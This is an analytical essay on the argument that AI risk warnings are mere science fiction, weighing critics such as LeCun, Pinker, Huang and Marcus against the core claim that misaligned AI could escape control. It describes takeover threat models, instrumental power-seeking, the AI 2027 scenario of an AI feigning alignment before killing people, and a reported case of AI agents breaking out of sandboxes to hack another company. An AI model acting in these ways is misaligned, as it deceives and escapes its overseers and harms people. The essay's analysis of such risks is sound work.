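# Dismissing AI risk by rebutting its science-fiction versions

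## The argument and the claims it is aimed at

One common argument against warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that they describe the plot of a science-fiction film, usually *The Terminator* (1984). Nothing like the film could happen, the argument goes, so people have no good reason to fear AI. The argument appears in newspaper columns and in interviews with computer scientists and technology executives. Many of its opponents reply that the film is a straw man, a misrepresentation of their position that is easier to refute than the real one. Others defend the films as broadly right, and some critics think the whole subject distracts from harms that AI causes now.

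Two fictional machines come up often. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, is a military computer system that becomes self-aware, fights off its operators' attempt to shut it down and launches a nuclear war (plot summary in R Street Institute's *As AI advances, when will the Terminators arrive?*). HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a spaceship's computer that kills most of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it.

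The columnist Rich Lowry gave a short example of the argument in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, published in The Patriot Post on 14 September 2026. Six days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent (Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). Lowry began with Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator* that gains control of America's nuclear weapons and turns them on humanity. He wrote that people have seen how the film ends and are unlikely to be foolish enough to hand an AI the same weapons. He conceded that science fiction has sometimes been prescient, but "that doesn’t mean that we are living in the plot of *The Terminator*".

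In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. People who fear a catastrophe from AI fear what happens in films such as *The Terminator*.
2. What happens in those films is too implausible to fear.
3. So the fear of a catastrophe from AI is unfounded.

Whether step 3 follows depends on how one reads step 1. Step 1 could mean that people fear the events of the film and nothing else. Step 3 then follows, but step 1 is false of anyone who has a different scenario in mind. Step 1 could also mean that people fear something similar to the film. That is easier to believe, but getting from step 2 to step 3 then requires the extra premise that whatever makes the film implausible also makes the similar scenario implausible.

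Lowry's column gives two reasons, and only the second might supply this premise. The first is that nobody would give an AI system nuclear weapons. If so, Skynet loses its means of attack, but dangers that don't involve nuclear weapons remain. The second is that people could presumably unplug or contain an AI that lacks physical agency. If true, this counts against almost any story of AI takeover, fictional or not, because nearly all of them assume that people fail to switch the system off. That assumption is a shared premise, meaning that both the film and the serious warning depend on it, so an objection to it applies to both.

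Any numbered version of the argument is a reconstruction, and a columnist might not accept every line of it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* when they put three other popular objections into premises and conclusions. They observed that critics of the warnings had made their case mostly in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, and that few scholars had worked it out in full.

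### The core risk claim

The argument has to refute the core risk claim, which is that AI may become more capable than people while pursuing goals that conflict with theirs, and so cause a catastrophe. A fictional version adds film-like details to that claim, such as a machine that hates its makers or an assassin from the future.

The word "may" matters in the core risk claim. Hubinger's estimate goes well beyond that claim because it adds a probability, a date and the worst possible outcome. A person could reject all three and still think the danger real. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed a date of this sort in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026). Refuting that forecast would leave open what happens after 2030.

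Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Warnings about AI with goals of its own typically assume either superintelligence or, as a lower bar, AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as an unrecoverable dystopia. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to restrict the term to extinction because most public discussion is about that. They also found that both advocates and critics switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without distinguishing them, which makes it hard to tell which claim a rebuttal has refuted.

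Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, describes two ways it can arise without anyone wanting it. A developer may specify a goal that only approximates the real one. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

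How advocates get from such modest failures to catastrophe is partly a matter of record. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of differing opinions about AI risk, contains a line of reasoning that appears 14 times among 12 speakers:

- AI systems become vastly more capable and pursue goals out of line with human welfare.
- In pursuing those goals they often develop subgoals, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources.
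- Most of the goals that such systems could have leave no place for humans.
- A sufficiently capable system therefore overrides or displaces humanity.

Four speakers make another argument, based on the gap in intelligence alone, that people cannot control or negotiate with something far more capable than they are. These are summaries, and the speakers may have put things more colourfully, but neither summary mentions robots, machines becoming conscious or machines resenting people. That is evidence against the strict reading of step 1, at least for people who argue about AI in public. It doesn't show what the wider public fears.

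The core risk claim concerns loss of control over misaligned systems. Misuse, in which people use AI to harm other people, is a separate danger and easier to illustrate. Swoboda and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers repurposed an AI system designed to find therapeutic molecules to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Lowry accepts that criminals and terrorists might exploit advanced AI, but calls the case of a malicious person with an AI-designed virus a "different scenario" from AI turning on people of its own volition. Franzen, a technology journalist, considers misuse the greater worry and argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. That last objection challenges the core risk claim directly, without relying on science fiction, because it denies that great capability and hostile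 goals would occur together.

In practice the two dangers overlap. A person might instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI deserves its freedom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. This definition covers both that case and ones in which people passively cede control without any resistance from the AI.

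### What the claim does not require

The core risk claim does not require AI to hate humanity, the detail that critics most often find absurd. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats "Will AI hate humanity?" as the wrong question because it makes the danger seem to depend on human-like hostility. A system that selects actions to complete a task may select some that secure more resources or keep it running, because these improve its chances of success. The paper adds that this does not imply that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention, a qualification that advocates sometimes omit.

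*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical paper, also describes a risk that doesn't depend on malice. It gives conditions under which virtually any objective of bringing about certain outcomes leads to catastrophe if the AI system pursuing it is capable enough. The risk comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". The core risk claim is about systems that no longer make the mistakes Lowry points to, such as getting basic arithmetic or the New York Yankees roster wrong. Lowry is quite possibly right that a chatbot which makes those mistakes could hardly organise an apocalypse.

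The argument does not require consciousness either, in the sense of subjective experience. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls the contrary view a common misconception. A chess program can beat its opponent whether or not it has subjective experience, and the same holds for a system that plans in a wider domain. The misconception has a long history, and Yampolskiy's taxonomy of objections to concern about AI, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), includes "AI Can't be Conscious".

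Another objection is that AI has no body and therefore cannot hurt anyone. The core risk claim does require that a system have some way to affect the world, but a humanoid robot is only one of many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists internet connections, cloud computing, conversations with users and links to other software, and says the danger depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and what permissions people grant. A system with access to cloud infrastructure, for example, has opportunities to cause harm that a customer service chatbot lacks. The lack of a body is therefore not a serious objection, although an argument that no AI could ever obtain enough access would be.

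The last detail the argument doesn't need is the sudden awakening. Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, and Lowry treats this moment as the equivalent of an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI might improve itself faster and faster. Both are fast, but an intelligence explosion is a growth in ability and doesn't involve becoming aware. Many advocates do rely on an intelligence explosion, and it is a step in the version of the argument that Swoboda and colleagues set out. The core risk claim is weaker than that version and doesn't specify a pace, so it allows for a misaligned system that outgrows human control over years.

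### Four meanings of "that is science fiction"

People who call AI risk science fiction may mean that the scenario is implausible, that the fear comes from stories, that the claim is speculation without evidence, or that talking about the risk does harm. A reply to one of these objections can leave the others unanswered.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, told an audience in Seoul in October that AI taking over the world is only science fiction, by which he meant that it is implausible. According to Park Ji-eun (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman ruler can appear overnight. The first reason is about present systems, and the second is strongest against a sudden takeover. To answer the core risk claim, LeCun would also have to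 show that AI will stay controllable as it improves, or that gradual progress gives people enough time to correct it.

Some people reject the idea of AI risk because they think the fear comes from stories. National Geographic, for instance, credits HAL with planting in the public's imagination the idea that machines will one day become too intelligent to control. Rejecting the idea for that reason is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it. Answering it takes both evidence about whether films really produce the fear and reasons for the belief that don't depend on films. A person can be influenced by films and also have such reasons. In R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), Steven Greenhut admits that a taste for dystopian movies makes it easy to start thinking about a bunker. He also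 cites evidence that doesn't come from films, a British research group's count of 1,664 real-world loss-of-control incidents in 2026, though he likens it to a scene just before Skynet wakes.

A critic can object that AI risk is "speculation without evidence" without mentioning a film. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that nobody had yet observed the phenomena that predictions of extinction require. Answering this objection requires evidence and some agreement on what would count as evidence for an event that has never happened. More evidence has appeared since El Louadi wrote. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities in laboratory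 settings, but judged that current systems could not combine them well enough to escape control. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still reported that "we're not there yet", but cited recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Emily Bender, a linguist, makes a related complaint in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), that today's tools share little with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction. That may well be true, but the core risk claim is about later systems and does not require them to feel anything.

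Finally, "science fiction" can be a complaint about the effects of warning about AI risk. Marcus holds that a constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios in *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* that frightening people away from AI is the greater danger. Settling this complaint requires evidence of how the warnings affect policy, investment and public attention. Whether the warnings are true is a separate question, because a claim can be harmful or harmless whether or not it is true.

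A single speaker may shift from one meaning to another within minutes. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, the machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He said that "none of the steps in this argument is credible", referring to the reasoning that leads Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, to expect superintelligence. This is a charge of implausibility, which Hinton's defenders would have to answer step by step, starting with the idea, which Jordan attributes to Hinton, that we understand the brain well enough to copy it in silicon. Jordan also said that far-fetched talk is fine behind the scenes but "very, very harmful" once it becomes the dominant discourse. Whether such talk does harm is a separate question from whether Hinton's steps are correct, so answering one does not settle the other.

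## The case that AI takeover is a film plot

Lowry's column relies on the hope that people will never arm a machine. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun went further in 2019, arguing in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that a machine would have no wish to use weapons even if it had them. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar argument since 2015. All three think takeover stories give machines a motive that belongs to animals.

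### Why a machine would not want power

Zador and LeCun begin with HAL and Skynet. They think such stories have hardened into something like a law of science fiction: any computer that becomes clever enough will fight to survive, and will probably end up ruling people in order to do so. They reject the law for these reasons:

1. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and skills and to use them in pursuit of a goal. It provides the means, and the goal comes from somewhere else.
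2. In animals, the goals came from natural selection, which favoured whatever helped them to survive and reproduce. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors to gain social dominance, so people now tend to confuse the two.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection and had no need to evolve a survival instinct.
4. An AI system will therefore serve the goals that people set for it, and will not seek power for itself.

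Other animals provide evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive for dominance. Elephants and orangutans are among the most intelligent species, yet female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans do not seek dominance. Male elephants often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that the pursuit of dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Two species are a small sample, but one clear case of an intelligent animal that doesn't try to dominate is enough for the first step of the argument, that intelligence doesn't guarantee a drive to dominate.

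The weak point lies between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 removes one source of a drive for power, and step 4 requires that there be no other. Training might be another source, since a system can learn a goal that its developers never intended, as the coin-collecting agent did. A system might also seek power without any drive for it, as an instrumental goal, meaning one that it pursues because it helps to achieve another. Zador and LeCun name HAL and Skynet but do not discuss instrumental goals, although their own definition of intelligence, as the use of means in pursuit of a goal, leaves room for them. (LeCun did argue about the point with the computer scientist Stuart Russell around the time the article appeared.)

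They do cite Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots in his fiction to injure people, as a recognition that intelligence can serve whatever goals we choose. But the law only describes what a designer would want. The problem of misalignment is whether developers can reliably give a system the goal they have in mind, and the article offers no answer to it.

Zador and LeCun accept that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight World War III, but maintain that even those robots would remain under human command. Unlike most sceptics, they do not argue that AI will be too weak to threaten anyone. This makes their argument bold but vulnerable, because if AI could take over without a motive to do so, the article has no separate argument about the limits of AI to fall back on. They do acknowledge other dangers. They expect people to turn AI into a weapon, and they mention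 a study that found 47 percent of American jobs at risk in the long run.

### Pinker and the alpha male

Pinker wrote in 2015 that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017) quotes the line with approval. Pinker suggested that AI might just as naturally develop "along female lines" and solve problems without any desire to dominate. He doesn't need to show that it will for this to work as a counterexample, because anyone who can easily imagine a peaceable superintelligence has already stopped treating conquest as part of intelligence.

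Pinker explained the mistake more fully in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. In his account, people picture intelligence as a single quantity that humans have more of than animals, and that future machines will have more of than humans. Since humans have domesticated or exterminated animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved less advanced ones, they assume a smarter machine will do the same to us. Pinker replies that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that human reasoning happens to come with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources, but that no law makes every intelligent agent a megalomaniac.

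Pinker also addresses a newer fear that has little to do with *The Terminator*, that a machine will harm people by accident while pursuing a goal they gave it. He distinguishes this from the "original sci-fi dystopia" of machines bent on domination. For example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its makers meant.

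This argument comes much closer to the core risk claim, so Pinker is not rebutting only films. The part about the AI's stupidity is less convincing, because it assumes that the danger comes from a misunderstanding. A system might understand its makers perfectly and still pursue something else. Pinker's own principle allows for this, since he holds that no amount of intelligence determines a system's goals. The part about human foolishness is harder to dismiss. It is a good objection to stories in which people give a new machine control of everything at once, but a weaker one to scenarios in which they delegate a little more each year to systems that have passed every test so far.

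The same essay gives two reasons to doubt that a machine could take power even if it wanted to. The first is that intelligence is a collection of tools for particular problems, and each tool depends on knowledge. Much of that knowledge comes only from observation and experiment, which take as long as the physical events involved, so a faster processor would not make an AI omniscient. The second is that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to build its processors, its power supply and any robots it used.

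### How LeCun and Pinker argue now

LeCun has hardly changed his view of whether machines would want to dominate. While he was still at Meta, according to The Decoder, he remarked that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. Speaking in India in February 2026, he said humans desire domination because they are social animals who crave prestige, whereas the 2019 article had stressed natural selection and testosterone. He said machines would want to dominate only "if we hardwire it into them", which of course nobody would do. ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) also quotes him as certain that superintelligence will come, though not from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His "hardwire" remark has the same weakness as the older argument, because he assumes that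 a machine has only the goals its developers deliberately gave it.

LeCun's argument now relies more on good engineering. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the fault lay with badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He called such incidents "totally preventable".

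LeCun may well be right about the cause. If so, the agents had no desire to dominate, as he would have predicted in 2019. But by his own explanation, they still ended up inside another company's computers while carrying out a task. Their lack of desire for power did not keep them where their operators wanted them, though better containment would have. This is a different reassurance from the one in the *Terminator* article, and it depends on engineers getting the containment right.

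In Seoul eleven days later, he offered similar reassurances. Park reports that he said developers can fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers, and that with suitable safety standards, AI development is safer than building jet aircraft. That comparison depends on how good the standards are. Engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes, but AI developers could not learn this way from an accident that ended human control.

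Pinker's position has shifted more than LeCun's, mostly in what he attacks. In a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, he compared the fear of annihilation by AI to the Y2K bug, which was supposed to crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him complaining that discussions of the subject are "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, real AI and other knowledge outside "the theater of the imagination".

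Pinker's tone toward the wider subject was milder by the autumn of 2026. After the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate, he replied with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), whose subtitle included the concession that "the dangers of AI are real". He still called most doomsday scenarios preposterous, starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

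In November he turned to *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander had co-written in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It brings them cures and prosperity, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because they are in its way. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, treats this scenario as barely credible, and points out that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three.

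Pinker is answering a real opponent, since people who take the danger seriously wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with dates and a method of killing. But its AI has no alpha-male psychology. It removes people because they are in the way, much as a builder clears trees, so Pinker needs his arguments about ability more than his argument about motive. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary, Robbins (2026) has Pinker rely on the machine's need for chips and electricity from humans, and dismiss estimates of extinction risk as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also has Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Introducing a podcast with Pinker on 27 November, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, Shermer (2026) still asked whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

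### Huang's request to policymakers

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a less theoretical version of the argument, but he has more influence. On the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026, he said that well-respected people had done a lot of damage by painting a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". He admitted it would be "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely. But he thought that when 90 percent of the message is pessimism, it frightens people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful, as TechSpot reported.

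By July he had dropped the concession. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he said it was "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He asked policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, and not to restrict AI because of scenarios that have not happened. He also said he feared the Trump administration might overcorrect.

It is sensible to ask for a wider range of advice. The request about scenarios would stop governments from legislating against fantasies, but it would also stop them from acting against any disaster that can happen only once, because once it has materialised it is too late to prevent. Under the same rule, governments could not act to prevent a nuclear war between great powers, since none has happened yet.

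Nvidia has a large financial stake in AI regulation, because rules that slowed the building or sale of AI would cost it money. It sells the hardware that runs AI and is a major supplier to both Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2025 it clashed with Anthropic over American limits on exporting advanced AI technology to countries such as China, and it has since won approval to resume some chip exports there. Axios noted that Huang gave the July interview at a Texas plant that makes AI systems for Nvidia.

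Huang makes the same sort of charge against others, saying that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage". LeCun says that many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he means effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk. In May 2026 LeCun gave the advice in the title of Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), because chief executives have a vested interest in making what they sell seem powerful. The advice would also apply to Huang and to LeCun himself, whose company AMI Labs is building an alternative to language models.

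Interests like these are a reason to check a claim, but they don't show that it is false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the charge that the warnings are self-interested with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The researchers may be mistaken, but few of them stand to gain from regulations that favour Anthropic.

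### The argument in two newspaper-style columns

Columnists tend to use the argument without the biology. Jordan Schachtel's *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist*, written for American Greatness and extracted in Welborn (2026), replaces the Terminator with Frankenstein's monster. Schachtel divides the debate into doomers, who "believe in unproven theory", and people grounded in reality. In this account, doomers see AI becoming more capable and take it for a sentient intelligence that will one day escape control. The account is about right that the core risk claim involves AI escaping control, but wrong that the claim depends on sentience.

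Schachtel then says that engineers must test and monitor the technology, and that it must sometimes be restricted if they are not confident in their controls. Anyone who wants these precautions already accepts that the controls might fail. Schachtel's remaining disagreement with the advocates is about how likely and how bad a failure would be, and comparing their fear to a gothic novel doesn't help settle either question.

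Lowry makes a similar slip in The Patriot Post. He fairly asks how a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone, and lists launching nuclear missiles, manufacturing killer robots and releasing a virus as things it would have to do. Later he argues against an agreement with China to slow research, because China might cheat and "we'd still get Skynet, only with Chinese characteristics". The joke reflects a worry that a rival country might build something dangerous that nobody can control. Lowry needs to explain why this could happen in China but not in California.

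### Three defences of the argument

The approach has some value despite the errors in these columns. Someone who answers a warning about AI by talking about *The Terminator* could defend doing so in at least three ways.

**Correcting the film version is a public service.** Many people may picture an army of resentful robots when they hear that AI is dangerous. If so, telling them that intelligence does not bring a hunger for power would correct a false belief, whatever experts think. This defence works only if many people hold the film-like belief and the correction leaves them better informed overall. Zador and LeCun assert that power-hungry robots are what "seems to worry people most", but cite no survey to support it.

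Correcting a film's mistakes about AI also doesn't show that real AI is safe. A biologist who explains that sharks do not seek revenge has said something true and useful, but has not shown that a particular beach is safe. Zador and LeCun move from HAL and Skynet to the conclusion that people dramatically overestimate the threat of any accidental AI takeover. That is a claim about the real world, and it needs their whole argument to support it. Readers who learned only that the films are silly would have learned something, but they would be misinformed if they concluded that researchers had ruled out loss of control.

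**The film and the serious claim may share a false premise.** This defence could do the most damage to the core risk claim, provided the premise is both false and necessary to the claim. The idea that intelligence brings a drive to dominate may well be false, but the core risk claim doesn't need it, for the reasons already given about instrumental goals. Pinker's two points about ability support this defence better, because *The Terminator* and *AI 2027* both depend on a machine that can outwit people and keep going without their help.

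In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers the first of those points by arguing that no theory of intelligence is necessary. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent still, and nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. Alexander adds that the models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, which would be surprising if each ability were a separate tool.

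Events so far have favoured Alexander. In 2019 Pinker wrote that AI was limited to problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning, and in 2023 he doubted that it would improve exponentially. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But a system can make progress in mathematics without observing anything, so the result doesn't refute Pinker's claim that knowledge of the world takes time to gather. That claim refutes the core risk claim only if the knowledge needed to escape human control is slow to gather and people would notice the system gathering it. Models' skill at political forecasting suggests that they can already learn a good deal about the world from what people have written.

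How much an AI depends on human help is determined by how people set things up. In 2019 Pinker could say that no AI program had made a move toward taking over the lab. An AI with no connections would be a brain in a vat, but OpenAI's agents were connected well enough to reach Hugging Face, though they were still a long way from making their own chips. Dependence on human help would protect us if people kept control of essential industries and could tell when a system was manipulating them. According to Robbins's account, Alexander expects people to hand over that control voluntarily.

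**Exaggerated fear does harm.** Pinker gives the fullest list of harms. Fear of an imaginary "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of weapons that Iraq might be developing served to justify the 2003 invasion. Attention is limited, so exotic dangers can draw it away from climate change and nuclear war, and others make this complaint about AI warnings in particular. People who believe they are doomed may also stop trying. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones.

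The military examples show that false alarms can be disastrous, but they are not evidence for Huang's policy over a slower one. In both cases a government overestimated an enemy and rushed to arm itself or to attack. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a country that hurries to build superintelligence because it fears that a rival will build it first. The survey shows that gloom and withdrawal are correlated, which could be because gloomy warnings make people withdraw or because withdrawn people are more likely to believe them.

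In *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026), LeCun says that predictions of mass unemployment are making high-school students depressed, although these predictions concern jobs rather than extinction. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear their work could cause serious harm. Their distress is harmful even if their fears are correct, just as an accurate diagnosis can upset a patient.

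Another kind of harm is bad reasoning about risk. In *Apocalyptomania*, from around 2017, the philosopher Don Howard argued that if people treat extinction as infinitely bad, even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every benefit. They would then have to reject every innovation, since each carries some remote chance of catastrophe. Howard is right about that form of argument, but someone like Hubinger doesn't rely on it. His estimate of more than 10 percent is high enough to matter without treating extinction as infinitely bad. Howard also assured readers that nobody was trying to build a general AI, which was wrong even then, since DeepMind and OpenAI were both openly pursuing one.

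The defence from costs succeeds only if the fear is greater than the danger justifies and the warnings do more harm than they help to prevent. Calling the fear "exaggerated" assumes the first condition, so anyone who uses the defence still needs to estimate the danger. On the second, Huang claimed that fear deters people from investing in safer AI. Figures for safety spending could test this claim, but he gave none, and fear may be part of the reason why anyone funds safety research at all.

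## The case that takeover stories distract from present harms

Pinker lists distraction as one of several harms of exaggerated fear, and Zador and LeCun touched on it in 2019, but for another group of critics it is the main objection. These critics say that AI already harms people through fraud, fake images and biased decisions, and that talk of a machine takeover helps the companies responsible escape scrutiny. A critic could believe this and still think a takeover is possible, but in practice those who make this objection usually doubt the danger too.

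### Gebru and the pause letter

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made this argument in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a paper that Gebru had written with Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, Gebru and three co-authors endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals and steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds".

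Most of this reply is about responsibility, and only the word "imagined" resembles the *Terminator* argument. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says the harms are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It calls for regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's account of AI benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to that institute at the time.

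Gebru has since become blunter. In an October interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she accused AI companies of "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their favor, when existing laws could hold them liable.

### Coxon's warning

The critics of autumn 2026 were mostly answering Jacob Coxon, whose resignation also prompted Lowry's column. Coxon, then 27, had worked for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, on the first stage of training language models. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

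Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was narrower than most summaries of it. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, not that it was fake, and that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also said private companies should not be making this decision alone, which is close to Gebru's view. Hubinger agreed with him and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. These statements are good evidence of what some people at the two companies believe, but weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

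Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a British MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

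Lichtenberg gives two possible reasons for the difference. Americans had turned against new data centres earlier in the year, so the post reached people who already distrusted the industry. The post may also have set off an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claim.

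In an early reply, *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) warned that people who blindly believe such advocates would miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval as AI changes work and communication. Marcus and the science writer Philip Ball made the case at greater length.

### Marcus on money and extinction

Little of Marcus's post is about fiction, although its subtitle mentions "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". He defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts Coxon's account of how people at the two companies think. In another post, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he says that Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but calls Coxon's account of the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)".

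His main complaint is that a decade of warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists put in billions more each time someone announces that AI will kill everyone. He considers that concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. But investors also had other reasons to put money into AI, such as the success of ChatGPT. Warnings can also hurt the industry, as the proposals for a pause and a ban show.

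Marcus also has a substantive objection. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, and people failed to unplug them, an advocate would still have to explain how this led to the death of every human being. Marcus has never seen a sophisticated explanation. The best attempt he knows of is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He enjoyed it as science fiction and as a call to take the risk seriously, but found its account of extinction weak.

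That is a serious problem for anyone who forecasts extinction. But the core risk claim requires only a catastrophe, and a takeover that left many survivors with no say in their future would be one. Marcus also grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. When the book came out, he advised readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." His position therefore differs from the one his 2026 subtitle suggests.

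### Ball on fantasies and framing

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that the dangers that urgently need legislation include fraud, AI-generated child pornography, copyright breaches and deepfakes that subvert democracy. He cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who suggested that claims about existential threats may obscure these dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Such claims may even help to sell AI by making it seem powerful enough to end civilisation. Ball still believes that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said.

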